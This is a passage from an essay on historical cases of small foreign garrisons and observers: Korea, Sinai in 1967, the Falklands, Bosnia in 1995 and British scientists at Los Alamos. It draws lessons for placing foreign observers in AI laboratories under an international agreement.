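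Frederick and colleagues also studied troops that the United States rushed to crises already under way. About two-thirds of all crises escalated to major clashes or war, but only a little over a quarter did so when American forces arrived. No crisis escalated that far after the United States sent ground forces. There were only about two dozen such deployments, and presidents may have avoided sending troops where war looked certain. The threatened countries were no more likely to get what they wanted from the crisis. Reinforcements seem to help preserve the existing situation, but not to reverse what the other side has already done.

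Slack's dissertation *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018) makes the strongest case that small garrisons can prevent conventional wars. Nationalism exists everywhere, so an attacker understands without being told that killing another country's soldiers will bring that country into the war. But the sending state must also be able to bring in a second wave of troops, so that the attacker expects to lose whatever it seizes and sees no point in invading.

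Slack and Reiter agree that a handful of soldiers will not deter an attack unless a larger force would follow. They disagree about whether the handful adds to the deterrent effect of that larger force. The surveys suggest that the nationalist reaction in Slack's theory is weaker than the theory requires, but deterrence depends on how the attacker expects the public to react. The 1950 invasion is hard for both sides to explain, because the United States could send reinforcements but Stalin expected to win before they arrived.

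Slack also predicts that a determined attacker will turn to methods that do not trigger the tripwire. The Berlin Wall fits this prediction well, and so does much of North Korea's behaviour since 1953.

Garrisons are also meant to reassure the allies they protect. The political scientists Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg argue that these allies care about what the troops could do in a fight as well as the resolve that their presence shows. A tripwire force may therefore fail to reassure an ally even if it deters the enemy.

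### The American force since 1953

The Korean War ended in an armistice in July 1953, and the United States and South Korea signed a defence treaty that October. Each promised to respond to an attack on the other "in accordance with its constitutional processes", which leaves both considerable discretion. American troops stayed in South Korea, and for decades their main ground force was stationed between the border and Seoul, where a North Korean army heading for the capital would have run into it.

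North Korea has not invaded again, but it has killed Americans and South Koreans in smaller attacks, and the American response has been restrained. In August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers with axes in a dispute over a tree in the border zone. Three days later the United States and South Korea sent a large force, with bombers overhead, to cut the tree down. Kim Il Sung expressed regret, and there was no war. The officers died in the most exposed position in Korea, but North Korea was not trying to take territory, so the incident did not test what would have happened in an invasion.

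It is hard to know how much the garrison contributed to the long peace, because other things may also have deterred an attack. South Korea became far richer than the North and built a powerful army. The United States had nuclear weapons, and after 1953 neither Moscow nor Beijing could assume that the Americans would stay out of a second war.

The force has also become less like a tripwire. Under agreements from the early 2000s, most of the troops moved to Camp Humphreys, a large base about 40 miles south of Seoul, and the headquarters followed in 2018. American soldiers still train near the border, but North Korea could now seize or shell something there without immediately striking the main American force. An invasion of the whole country would still involve that force. Poast and Reiter cite a 2021 RAND report that called the American force "modest". According to the report, North Korea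 would be most tempted to attack if it believed it could conquer the South in seven days.

US presidents have repeatedly tried to bring troops home from South Korea without anyone forcing them out. According to Fitzgerald, Truman, Eisenhower, Nixon, Carter and Bush all favoured reductions. Carter proposed withdrawing all ground forces in 1977 but backed down after a political and military outcry. The force still shrank from about 41,000 in the late 1970s to fewer than 30,000. The figure used in current debates is 28,500.

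In August 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to "substantially reduce" its joint exercises with South Korea, hours before they were due to begin. He complained about the cost and about Seoul's refusal to join actions against Iran, and mentioned his good relationship with the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un (Pitas, Lawder and Kim, 2026, *Trump orders Pentagon to cut back military exercises with South Korea*). Three days later the allies agreed to shorten the exercises and scale back field training (Lee and Kim, 2026, *US, South Korea to cut length, scope of military drills*).

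In October, by contrast, a US Army commander called for more frequent exercises that would draw on lessons from Ukraine, Seck (2026) reports in *US Army generals propose larger-footprint, more frequent military exercises in Korea*. But the purpose of the force is also widening. Lieutenant General Joe Hilbert, who commands the Eighth Army in South Korea, said his troops must be ready to deploy beyond the peninsula, according to The Korea Times' *US troops in S. Korea must be ready for missions beyond peninsula* (2026). The Trump administration wants South Korea to take the main responsibility for deterring the North. By Gartzke and Kagotani's reasoning, soldiers who may leave for another crisis are a weaker signal of how much South Korea matters to the United States.

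The two governments are also negotiating over who would command South Korean forces in a war, a role that now belongs to an American general. Bahk (2026) reports in *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027* that they postponed their annual defence meeting, where Seoul had hoped to make progress on this, until early 2027. In *한미연합사 '해체 수순'*, the South Korean defence journalist Oh (2026) argues that the centre of American command in the region is already moving to Japan.

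Congress has tried to make a withdrawal harder. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would tighten oversight of any cut below 28,500 troops, according to Edaily's *美의회, 한미 전작권 전환 평가·보고 의무 강화 추진* (2026). In July the House passed its own version by 216 to 212, with a limit on spending to reduce the force, as Lim (2026) reports in *美하원, 국방비 1700조원 승인*. Such a limit can keep soldiers in South Korea, but it does not stop a president from cancelling their exercises or preparing them to fight elsewhere.

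## Sinai 1967, the Falklands 1982 and Bosnia 1995: small foreign forces sent home, captured or held

The Soviet Union could not remove the Western garrison from Berlin without a fight, and a North Korean army could not have reached Seoul without meeting American troops. Other small foreign forces have been easier to deal with. Egypt ordered a United Nations force to leave in 1967. Argentina captured a British garrison in 1982 without killing any of its men, and in 1995 the Bosnian Serbs took UN peacekeepers prisoner and used them as a shield against air strikes. A state that wanted to get rid of foreign observers in its AI laboratories would probably try one of these methods before it considered hurting anyone.

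### Sinai: a force that stayed by consent

Israel, Britain and France invaded Egypt in autumn 1956, after President Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalized the Suez Canal. The UN General Assembly set up the United Nations Emergency Force (UNEF) to supervise the ceasefire, and from early 1957 the force patrolled the line between Egypt and Israel. It also held a post at Sharm el Sheikh, on the Strait of Tiran, the sea route to Israel's southern port of Eilat. The Assembly wanted UN troops on both sides of the line, but Israel refused to have them, so the whole force stood on land that Egypt owned or controlled.

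According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1967), the United Nations Emergency Force (UNEF) had 3,378 men from seven countries in May 1967, but only about 1,800 were available to watch a 295-mile line. They carried light weapons and could open fire only in self-defence, as a last resort. The Secretary-General, U Thant, explained that the force had kept the line quiet for ten years because Egypt had voluntarily kept its army out of a buffer zone. UNEF had no authority to stop Egyptian soldiers from entering it.

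On the evening of 16 May 1967 an Egyptian brigadier handed UNEF's commander, the Indian general Indar Jit Rikhye, a letter from the Egyptian chief of staff. Egypt was massing troops in Sinai, supposedly in case Israel attacked another Arab country. The chief of staff asked Rikhye to withdraw the UN soldiers from their border posts immediately, for the sake of their "complete security". The brigadier added that Egyptian forces had to control Sharm el Sheikh and El Sabha, a post in Sinai, that night, and that there might be a clash if the UN troops stayed. Rikhye replied that he took orders only from the Secretary-General.

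A few hours later, U Thant told Egypt's ambassador to the UN that Egypt was entitled to withdraw its consent, but that the government had to ask him directly. He said he would treat even a request for UNEF to step back from the line temporarily as a request to leave altogether, because he would not ask peacekeepers to stand aside so that two armies could fight.

Egyptian soldiers began taking over UN posts before Egypt had formally asked the UN force to leave. On 17 May they occupied the observation post at El Sabha. The next day they forced Yugoslav sentries out of two more posts and gave a platoon fifteen minutes to leave its camp. Two artillery shells, apparently Egyptian ranging shots, burst between two UN camps. The sentries did not fight back because they had no mandate to. Egypt's formal request reached U Thant at noon in New York on 18 May, and he agreed to it about seven hours later.

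### Did U Thant have to comply?

U Thant gave legal and practical reasons for withdrawing UNEF. The force had entered Egypt by agreement with its government, and he thought the agreement lapsed when Egypt withdrew its consent. He also feared for the soldiers' safety and doubted that he could keep them supplied in a hostile country. Meanwhile, Egypt's foreign minister had called in the ambassadors of the countries that supplied the troops and told them the force must leave. Two of those governments soon told U Thant that they would withdraw their contingents, so UNEF was starting to break up before he had ordered anyone to leave.

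He thought of appealing to Nasser to reconsider, but the foreign minister sent word that Egypt would sternly rebuff any appeal. He also asked Israel's ambassador about moving the force to the Israeli side of the line, which the ambassador called entirely unacceptable.

His critics relied mainly on the *Aide Memoire* (1957), a private memorandum by his predecessor, Dag Hammarskjöld. It describes how Hammarskjöld tried to limit Egypt's freedom to expel the force without denying its sovereign right to do so. In November 1956 UNEF's first soldiers waited at an airbase in Naples while he and the Egyptian government argued over who could end the mission. Egypt's foreign minister at the time later compared the force to a fire brigade, which has no right to stay in the house once the fire is out.

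Hammarskjöld wanted Egypt to promise that UNEF would leave only if the General Assembly agreed, but he thought Egypt would never accept this explicitly, so he drafted a vaguer text. Egypt declared that it would be guided "in good faith" by its acceptance of the Assembly's resolution on the force, and the UN declared itself willing to keep the force there until its task was complete. Nasser understood the implication and resisted for most of a seven-hour meeting. He gave in after Hammarskjöld had threatened three times to propose immediate withdrawal of the troops.

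Hammarskjöld understood the text to mean that any Egyptian request for UNEF to leave would go to the General Assembly, which would decide whether the force had finished its task. If the Assembly decided it had not and Egypt expelled the force anyway, Egypt would be breaking an agreement with the UN.

The memorandum became public only after the 1967 war had begun. It contradicted U Thant's policy, according to JTA's *Secret Document on U.N. Forces in Egypt Reveals Withdrawal Was Premature*. JTA's *Thant Mum on the Document Egyptians Claim Lack of Knowledge* reports the Egyptian delegation's answer that its government had never heard of the memorandum and was not bound by it. U Thant said that a private note could not change an official agreement, and that the "task" in 1956 had been to supervise the end of the fighting. UNEF began guarding the line the following year, and Egypt had never promised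 how long that would last.

U Thant seems to have had the stronger legal argument. Hammarskjöld had got Nasser to sign an ambiguous text and then recorded his own interpretation where Nasser could not see it. An AI agreement could easily have the same flaw if negotiators settled on vague wording about when observers may be sent home because the host state would reject anything clearer.

The critics have a stronger case politically. A debate in the General Assembly would have made Egypt defend the expulsion in public and might have gained some time. U Thant doubted that the Assembly would have taken the matter up, because 82 members would have had to vote to add it to the agenda of the session then under way. No government immediately asked for a meeting of the Assembly or the Security Council after his first reports. He did not ask for one either, as he saw no useful purpose in it. The US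 State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode lists General Rikhye's later memoir, *The Sinai Blunder*.

Uri Avnery, an Israeli journalist and politician, thought that Nasser had never wanted UNEF to leave. In his view, Nasser wanted some of the troops to shift a little so that his move to the border would look more threatening, but U Thant refused a partial withdrawal, which left Nasser to choose between a full withdrawal and none. Egypt's demand for Sharm el Sheikh on the first night is some evidence against this, because an army there could close the strait. Still, although U Thant's rule kept Egypt from pushing the force aside one post at a time, the tactic Schelling warned about, it also made a compromise impossible.

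### The war in June

Nasser announced on 22 May that Egypt would close the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel attacked Egypt on 5 June and conquered all of Sinai within days. Most of the UN soldiers were still in their camps waiting for transport. Fourteen Indians and a Brazilian died, some when Israeli aircraft strafed a UN convoy and others from shellfire or a mine.

These deaths did not bring India or Brazil into the war. At the UN Security Council on 6 June, Brazil's delegate expressed his country's grief and supported a ceasefire. This was not a fair test of Schelling's argument, because neither government had promised to fight for anyone and nobody seems to have attacked UNEF to gain anything by it. But the two countries had kept well over a thousand soldiers between hostile armies without committing to act if they were harmed. Governments could send scientists to a foreign laboratory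 on the same terms.

*From peace(keeping) to war* (Carroll, 2005) notes that the withdrawal is commonly seen as one of the causes of the war. U Thant called this view superficial in a United Nations report. He wrote that the conflict between Israel and its neighbours had continued throughout, and that UNEF had lost its usefulness once Egyptian troops moved up to the line, two days before the formal request. Yet he said in the same report that the problem of Israel's access to the strait had stayed dormant for ten years only because UNEF was there. Both statements can be true, because UNEF could keep the dispute quiet only as long as Egypt was content to leave it quiet.

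Israel had predicted this in November 1956, when its delegate told the General Assembly that if Egypt could dismiss the force at will, it could build up its army behind the UN troops and dismiss them when it was ready. After the war began, the Israeli foreign minister, Abba Eban, asked the UN Security Council what use there was in an "umbrella which is taken away as soon as it begins to rain". He concluded that peacekeeping should depend less on arrangements the host country could end. His complaint was a little one-sided, since Israel had twice refused to have the force on its own territory, where Egypt could not have dismissed it.

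Resident observers would be much like UNEF. They would work on the host state's territory with its permission, and guards could walk them out of the building without resistance. The host state could claim to be acting for their safety, as the Egyptian chief of staff did. They might also reassure other governments while the host state was building up its lead.

But observers in AI labs would probably be more useful than UNEF as an alarm. Israel could see Egyptian divisions crossing the desert, so it learned little extra from UNEF's departure. For a government that cannot see what an AI company is training, the expulsion of its observers might be the first sign of trouble. UNEF's removal also mattered because Israel had a strong army ready to act and regarded the closure of the strait as grounds for war. A state that had fallen far behind in AI might have no comparable response.

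The UN's remedy for unilateral expulsion was to put troops on both sides. Reciprocal observers would have a similar advantage, since each government would know that if it expelled the other's observers, it would lose its own view of the other's laboratories. That would not restrain a state that no longer cared what its rivals were doing.

### The Falklands: a garrison captured without British deaths

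The Falkland Islands, in the South Atlantic, are a British territory that Argentina also claims. In 1982 they had fewer than 2,000 inhabitants and a British garrison of a few dozen Royal Marines, far too few to defeat an invasion.

Argentina's military junta found a way to confront them without setting off the reaction that a tripwire is supposed to produce. The plan for the landing, Operation Rosario, explicitly called for a quick operation with no military or civilian casualties and no hostility toward the islanders, according to *Estelas ajenas*, an article published by the Centro Naval, the Argentine naval officers' club.

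Argentine forces landed on 2 April 1982. Military Wiki, an online encyclopedia, lists 57 marines, 11 armed sailors and 40 local militia on the British side, against more than 600 Argentine marines and commandos. One section of British marines stopped an armoured landing vehicle with an anti-tank weapon, and shooting around the governor's residence killed one Argentine and wounded others. The governor, Rex Hunt, ordered the marines to lay down their arms at about half past nine that morning. None of the British marines had been hurt, and Argentina flew most of them out the same evening.

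The junta's plan had therefore worked, in that no British serviceman had died and within a day hardly any were left on the islands. The Argentine attackers accepted casualties of their own to achieve this.

The junta expected this to be the end of the fighting. A second article from the Centro Naval finds that the junta never believed before the landing that Britain would respond with military force. In *The Year of the Malvinas*, the admiral in charge of the planning recalls being ordered to plan the seizure of the islands but not their defence afterwards.

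The junta also misjudged the United States. On the morning of the invasion, Admiral Jorge Anaya, the navy's member of the junta, explained the operation to a visiting American admiral, who cancelled the rest of his stay. Anaya's aide later said that the navy had expected milder disapproval because the two countries' interests were converging. The conversation appears in the State Department's published records, *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume XIII*.

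Britain sent a naval task force within days and recaptured the islands by mid-June. About 900 people died in the war, including 255 British servicemen, far more than Britain would have lost if the entire original garrison had died fighting.

### Was it the garrison or the territory?

The timing suggests that the marines' fate was not the main reason for the British response, since Britain evidently did not wait to learn whether anyone had been hurt. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher let the navy start preparing a task force on 31 March, two days before the landing, when intelligence showed that an invasion was coming. On 2 April, the British ambassador in Buenos Aires said that his government was breaking off diplomatic relations. An American situation report from the same day, in the collection of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, includes both this news and a statement that there were no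 reports yet of fighting or casualties.

In the House of Commons the next day, Thatcher stressed that a foreign power had invaded British sovereign territory and that the islanders wished to remain British. She could have made the same speech if no marines had been there. Her government would also have struggled to survive if it had accepted the loss.

The garrison probably contributed to Britain's response. British newspapers printed a photograph of captured marines lying face down, which readers found humiliating. The marines' presence also made the Argentine action unmistakably an invasion. A few weeks earlier, Argentine scrap-metal workers had landed on South Georgia, a remote British island with no garrison, and raised their country's flag. Britain protested and sent one patrol ship with some marines. It might have reacted as mildly to a gradual civilian occupation of the Falklands,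 which the marines made harder.

As in Korea in 1950, deterrence failed because the attacker did not expect the sending state to fight, although it was willing to. Britain then replaced its token force with a larger garrison. In a later Commons debate, found in Margaret Thatcher Foundation records, a speaker complained that the new garrison outnumbered the islanders five to one and had so far cost £2 million for every adult islander. The speaker called this "Fortress Falklands" policy the outcome that every government had wanted least. The policy was roughly what Reiter and Poast recommend.

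Observers in a laboratory would resemble these forces in that they could easily be removed unharmed. If an observer spent a night in custody and flew home the next day, the public would have little to avenge, though pictures of scientists in handcuffs might have some of the effect of the photograph from the Falklands. Observers could also force the other side to choose between leaving them alone and taking a step that everyone would recognize as hostile. The marines forced that choice on the Falklands, but they could not do so on an island without a garrison.

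The main difference is that Britain went to war for its own territory, whereas the sending state would not own the laboratory and none of its citizens would live there permanently. If it reacted strongly to an expulsion, it would be because it cared about the AI agreement, and the number of observers would matter little. Britain could also undo the invasion by retaking the islands, which it did ten weeks later, in much the same condition. A task force could not take back any advantage in AI that the host state had gained in the meantime.

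### Bosnia: peacekeepers as a shield

War broke out in Bosnia in 1992 as Yugoslavia fell apart. The UN sent a peacekeeping force, UNPROFOR, whose lightly armed soldiers escorted aid convoys, monitored ceasefires and later guarded six "safe areas" that the Security Council had promised to protect. Many worked in places the Bosnian Serb army controlled or surrounded. NATO aircraft could bomb the Bosnian Serbs if the UN agreed. France and Britain, both NATO members, had the largest contingents on the ground and therefore risked their own soldiers' lives whenever they supported an air strike.

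In May 1995 the Bosnian Serbs took heavy weapons back from UN-guarded collection points around Sarajevo and stepped up their shelling. Lieutenant General Rupert Smith, the British commander of UNPROFOR in Bosnia, set a deadline for them to stop. When they ignored it, NATO bombed an ammunition depot near Pale, their headquarters town, on 25 May. The Bosnian Serbs shelled the safe areas in reply and killed 71 people in Tuzla. NATO bombed the depot again the next morning.

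Bosnian Serb soldiers then began seizing peacekeepers and unarmed UN military observers. They handcuffed some of them to poles at likely NATO targets, including the ammunition depot, and let television crews film them. The UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later found that the soldiers had taken more than 200 people hostage. Estimates at the time ran to nearly 400, probably because they also counted soldiers trapped at their posts. In 2016 the tribunal convicted the Bosnian Serb leader, Radovan Karadžić, of hostage-taking and much graver crimes.

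The air strikes stopped. UN headquarters in the region told commanders to put the safety of UN personnel ahead of carrying out the mandate, and the peacekeepers gave up the weapons collection points around Sarajevo. Unlike tripwire troops, the French, British and other soldiers in Bosnia made their own governments less willing to use force, and the Bosnian Serbs exploited this.

The hostage-taking still angered the sending states. On 27 May Bosnian Serb soldiers in French uniforms captured a French post at the Vrbanja bridge in Sarajevo. French troops stormed it within hours, and two of them died. In June France, Britain and the Netherlands began assembling a Rapid Reaction Force with artillery to protect the peacekeepers. The hostage-taking pushed these governments toward a tougher policy, as a tripwire theorist would expect, but they took most of the summer to act on it. In the meantime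 the captives gave them a strong reason not to bomb.

The Bosnian Serbs released the hostages in groups between 2 and 18 June, after President Slobodan Milošević of Serbia sent his security chief to arrange it. The UN released four Bosnian Serbs whom the French had captured at the bridge. People who studied the crisis still disagree about whether there was also a secret promise to end the air strikes. The Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, proposed such a bargain on 4 June to General Bernard Janvier, the French commander of UN forces in the former Yugoslavia. Janvier did not sign it, and the UN denied making a deal. Mladić may not have needed a deal, because the UN was by then extremely reluctant to ask for strikes.

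That reluctance had terrible consequences in July, when Mladić's army attacked Srebrenica, a safe area that a few hundred Dutch soldiers were guarding. UN commanders refused or delayed several Dutch requests for air support. On 11 July two NATO aircraft bombed the attackers. The Bosnian Serbs threatened to kill the Dutch soldiers they had already captured and to shell the refugees, and the Dutch defence minister asked the UN to stop the air strikes. The town fell that day, and Mladić's forces murdered some 8,000 Bosniak (Bosnian Muslim) men and boys. Concern for captured peacekeepers was only one reason for the weak response, and by the time of the threat it was probably too late for aircraft to save the town.

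### Clearing the way for August

Western governments then changed their approach. At a conference in London on 21 July, they threatened a much larger air campaign if the Bosnian Serbs attacked Goražde, another safe area. NATO later extended the threat to the remaining safe areas. The UN Secretary-General took away his civilian envoy's veto over strikes and left the decision to the military commanders. NATO also signalled that it would not readily stop a campaign once it had begun.

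The UN also reduced the number of peacekeepers who could be taken hostage. Smith pulled small groups out of exposed positions, and the British battalion in Goražde prepared to leave. On 28 August a mortar attack on a market in Sarajevo killed 43 people. Smith stalled in public until the last British soldiers had left Goražde that night. NATO began bombing early on 30 August and continued, with one pause, until mid-September.

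On the first day of the bombing, the Bosnian Serbs shot down a French aircraft and captured its two crew, whom they held until December. The bombing continued. Two airmen were a much smaller liability than several hundred peacekeepers, and the governments had decided in advance to accept such losses. It is hard to say which mattered more. The Rapid Reaction Force and a successful Croatian offensive had also weakened the Bosnian Serbs' position.

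Observers in an AI laboratory would most closely resemble the peacekeepers if the state that sent them considered destroying the laboratory. Because the observers would already be working in the building, their presence would protect it without the host state having to handcuff them there.

Observers would give a host state narrower protection than captives gave the Bosnian Serbs. The Bosnian Serbs were fighting a war and had just shelled civilians, so it was easy to believe that they might kill their captives. Threatening foreign scientists would do much more diplomatic damage to a government at peace. The mere presence of observers would also not deter sanctions or export bans, because these would not endanger them. The host state would have to arrest the observers, perhaps on spying charges, to gain any leverage over such measures.

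A sending state that intended to use force would presumably withdraw its observers first, as the UN did with the troops in Goražde. The British could leave without revealing much because their departure was already planned. If a government suddenly recalled all its scientists from a foreign laboratory, the host state might reasonably conclude that an attack was coming.

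## British scientists at Los Alamos and the end of nuclear sharing in 1946

British scientists in the United States during the Second World War are the closest historical case to foreign observers in an AI laboratory. Unlike the UN soldiers in Sinai and Bosnia, they had access to their hosts' secrets. From late 1943 some of them lived and worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Their government later obtained a signed promise that nuclear collaboration would continue after the war. But the United States stopped most of the sharing once the war ended, and in August 1946 a new law made it a crime.

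### How Britain came to need a promise

Britain was ahead at first. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham University, calculated that a bomb would need only a fairly small mass of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. A British government committee concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. An American committee that had seen the British reports agreed that November, but was less optimistic about cost and timing (Fakley 1983, *The British Mission*). Roosevelt had already suggested to Churchill in October that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. British officials hesitated, partly because they worried about security on the American side, and kept their project separate.

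They soon regretted it. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset". By then the US Army was taking over the American project. The project's leaders decided they could do without British help, and around the end of the year they stopped sharing most of what they knew, including the details of bomb design. Britain retaliated by sending no more scientists, and the Americans then cut off the remaining information. British planners considered building a bomb alone but found they could not finish it in time to affect the war in Europe.

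Britain negotiated its guarantee in 1943, when it had much less to offer than in 1941. Governments that want observers in a leading country's AI labs would presumably also get better terms by negotiating while that country still needs something from them.

### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943 (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other. They also promised not to use it against anyone else, or tell anyone else about it, without each other's consent. Britain let the US president decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive from atomic energy after the war.

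Scientists working on the same part of the research would exchange information fully. The two sides would share information about the large plants for producing uranium-235 and plutonium only through special arrangements in each field, and only if these helped to finish the bomb sooner. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian had to approve the arrangements. The United States could therefore withhold its most expensive knowledge without breaking the agreement.

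The agreement also gave British scientists no right to work in American laboratories. Its preamble justified the collaboration by the needs of "the present War", and only the commercial clause dealt with what would happen afterwards.

Britain held a veto over the use of the bomb, and the only decision it made under that power was to approve the bombing of Japan. Field Marshal Wilson, the senior British officer in Washington, gave his government's consent on 4 July 1945. Britain was also at war with Japan, so its consent is little evidence of whether a British objection would have stopped the United States.

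### What the scientists did and saw

Several leading British physicists arrived in the United States on the day Roosevelt and Churchill signed the agreement, before American officials had learned what was in it. Nobody would discuss the work with them, and they went home.

James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, led the mission that followed. The scale of the American effort amazed the British, and Chadwick decided that Britain should give up any wartime project of its own and send its scientists to help. By Fakley's count, 19 went to Los Alamos. About 35 joined a team at Berkeley, California, that was separating uranium-235 with electromagnets.

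At Los Alamos, the British scientists joined existing American groups, and six of them came to lead joint groups. James Tuck suggested the explosive lenses that made it possible to compress a bomb's core evenly from all sides. William Penney calculated the detonation height for the attacks on Japan and helped predict the blast damage (Piccolo, 2023, *Los Alamos and the British Mission*).

The British scientists at Los Alamos did not work in the groups that prepared plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy. Similarly, staff at a joint British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal could have data from American research reactors but not from the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, that produced plutonium for bombs. A British scientist could thus hold a senior post at Los Alamos without learning how to make the plutonium used in the Nagasaki bomb. An AI company could likewise let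 observers work closely with some teams and keep them away from others.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also visited Los Alamos as a consultant under British auspices. He wanted the British and American governments to tell other countries about the bomb, in the hope of agreeing on international control. Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea when they met at Hyde Park, New York, in September 1944. Their note of the meeting, in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), also calls for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Even the government that sent an observer may suspect him if he argues for restraint based on what he has seen.

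### The Hyde Park promise

The same note contained the promise Britain most wanted, that full collaboration on atomic energy for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Read literally, this wording meant the United States could not end the collaboration alone.

But the note was a private paper initialled by Roosevelt and Churchill, and almost none of Roosevelt's advisers knew about it. Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. When Wilson mentioned the note at a committee meeting in June, the Americans could not find their copy, and Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, had to ask London for one. *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill's reply, enclosed a photograph of the document, which a trusted officer had flown out. The American copy turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's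 naval aide, apparently because someone had thought Tube Alloys were ship's equipment.

Churchill lost office that July, so neither of the men who had made the promise was still in office when the war ended. Patell and Guest worry that a promise about AI might not survive a change of government, and the wartime promise had passed to officials who did not know it existed.

### How the sharing ended

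When the war ended, American officials told the British that they would receive no more information until the two governments had made new arrangements. Clement Attlee, the new prime minister, went to Washington in November 1945 to restore the exchange. He, President Truman and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy.

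They had not agreed on what the phrase meant. A longer paper by Anderson and General Leslie Groves, the head of the American bomb project, applied it only to basic scientific research. The Combined Policy Committee later had both papers before it, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*.

Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and asked for help. Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes two American objections. The first was that Britain was a bad place for such reactors because it would be very exposed in a future war. The second was that the UN Charter requires members to register their treaties, so a new sharing agreement would have become public just as the United Nations was starting to discuss international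 control of atomic energy. The Canadian member of the committee supported the Americans on the second point, and the talks broke down in April 1946.

Attlee protested to Truman that full cooperation could hardly mean less than a full exchange of information. Truman replied, in a message that appears in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of his memoirs, that nobody had told him the memorandum would oblige the United States to help build a British plant. If he had been told, he wrote, "I would not have signed the memorandum." Attlee responded in June with a long account of what British scientists had contributed. Truman did not answer immediately because Congress was about to settle the matter.

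A spy scandal had made sharing even harder to defend. Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected with evidence of Soviet espionage that helped to convict Alan Nunn May, a British scientist from the Montreal laboratory.

Senator Brien McMahon had introduced a bill in December 1945 to put atomic energy under civilian control. It originally allowed some international exchange of scientific information, and Groves opposed it partly because he thought its security provisions were weak, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes. Conservatives in Congress toughened the bill and renamed its section on the "Dissemination of Information" the "Control of Information". Under the McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, passing on "restricted data" could carry the death penalty, and Britain had no exemption. Brown points out that restricted data included civilian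 as well as military information.

The last British scientists were still at Los Alamos in the summer of 1946, and Penney took part in the American nuclear tests in the Pacific. After the new law came into force, the remaining British staff could not read their own reports. They left without having to be expelled, and the last of them, Ernest Titterton, went on 12 April 1947.

### Would it have helped if Congress had known?

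Congress passed the McMahon Act without knowing about the promises to Britain. It learned of the Quebec Agreement only in 1947 (International Churchill Society, 2013). The Soviet government already knew the agreement's terms, which one of its agents had reported to Moscow within about two weeks of the signing.

Churchill, who had returned to office in 1951, told the House of Commons that he had shown McMahon the agreement at the British embassy in Washington on 8 January 1952 (Hansard, 1954). The online article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gives McMahon's reply as "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act."

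The remark was generous to a visiting prime minister, but the events of 1947 make it hard to believe. Members of the congressional committee on atomic energy first heard about the agreement that May. They were outraged by the British veto over the American bomb and pressed Truman to get rid of it. Disclosing the agreement earlier might only have started the quarrel sooner.

Still, secrecy helped the Americans break the promise. If Congress had debated the agreement in 1946, members would at least have had to vote openly to break a commitment to a wartime ally. Because the agreement was secret, they could pass a law against sharing with foreigners in general without knowing that it broke that commitment.

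### Why it cost Washington so little

Audience costs arise only when the public knows about a commitment. The agreements were secret, so Attlee could not appeal to the British or American public and complained by telegram instead. In June 1947 his foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told the American ambassador that people in London felt the United States had not kept to the arrangements made at Quebec and Hyde Park. In *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*, Douglas (1947) reports answering that the American government was bound by its own legislation. Churchill asked Truman in 1951 for permission to publish the Quebec Agreement, and Truman refused. Churchill read it out in the Commons in April 1954. A few days later a Labour MP accused him of revealing it for party advantage.

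The United States had also already received most of what Britain could give. Groves often praised the British contribution but added that the Americans could have managed without it. He may have underrated the British scientists, and Fakley thinks there is no objective way to measure what they did. But by August 1945 the bombs worked, and Britain could not take back what its scientists had contributed, such as Tuck's lenses. The plants were all in the United States. Recalling the scientists in protest in 1946 would have hurt Britain more than the United States.

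Britain's one strong bargaining asset was uranium. During the war all the ore mined in the Belgian Congo had gone to the United States, but in July 1946 Britain and the United States began dividing new supplies equally. Britain had no large plants yet, so its stocks piled up while the American programme ran short. By late 1947 Britain held about 3,200 tons. The British negotiators who came to Washington that winter apparently had orders not to ship any of it.

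The British gave way within weeks. Under the agreement of January 1948, the United States received all the output of the Congo mines for two years and much of the British stockpile. The agreement also removed the consent clause, so Britain lost its formal say over the use of the American bomb. In return, Britain got an exchange of information on nine subjects, as far as American law allowed. Robert Lovett, a senior State Department official, told Congress, "We stand to learn more than we give" (Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*). He was trying to persuade sceptical legislators, but Arneson's later memorandum also records that the United States got most of the ore and shared less information than Britain wanted.

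Lovett said the Americans had changed British minds by arguing that no part of the Western world could feel secure if a lack of uranium held up American bomb production. Britain depended on those bombs for its defence against the Soviet Union, so it could not withhold uranium from the American programme without endangering itself. A country that supplied essential parts for AI computing would face the same difficulty if it relied on the leading AI power for protection.

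Having had scientists at Los Alamos added nothing to Britain's bargaining power in these talks. American officials do not seem to have worried about how the British public would react to the exclusion.

### What the British took home

The scientists did keep what they had learned. Britain had begun contingency planning for plutonium production in September 1945, and in January 1947 a small group of ministers decided to build a bomb. Penney led its design, and Britain tested it off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952.

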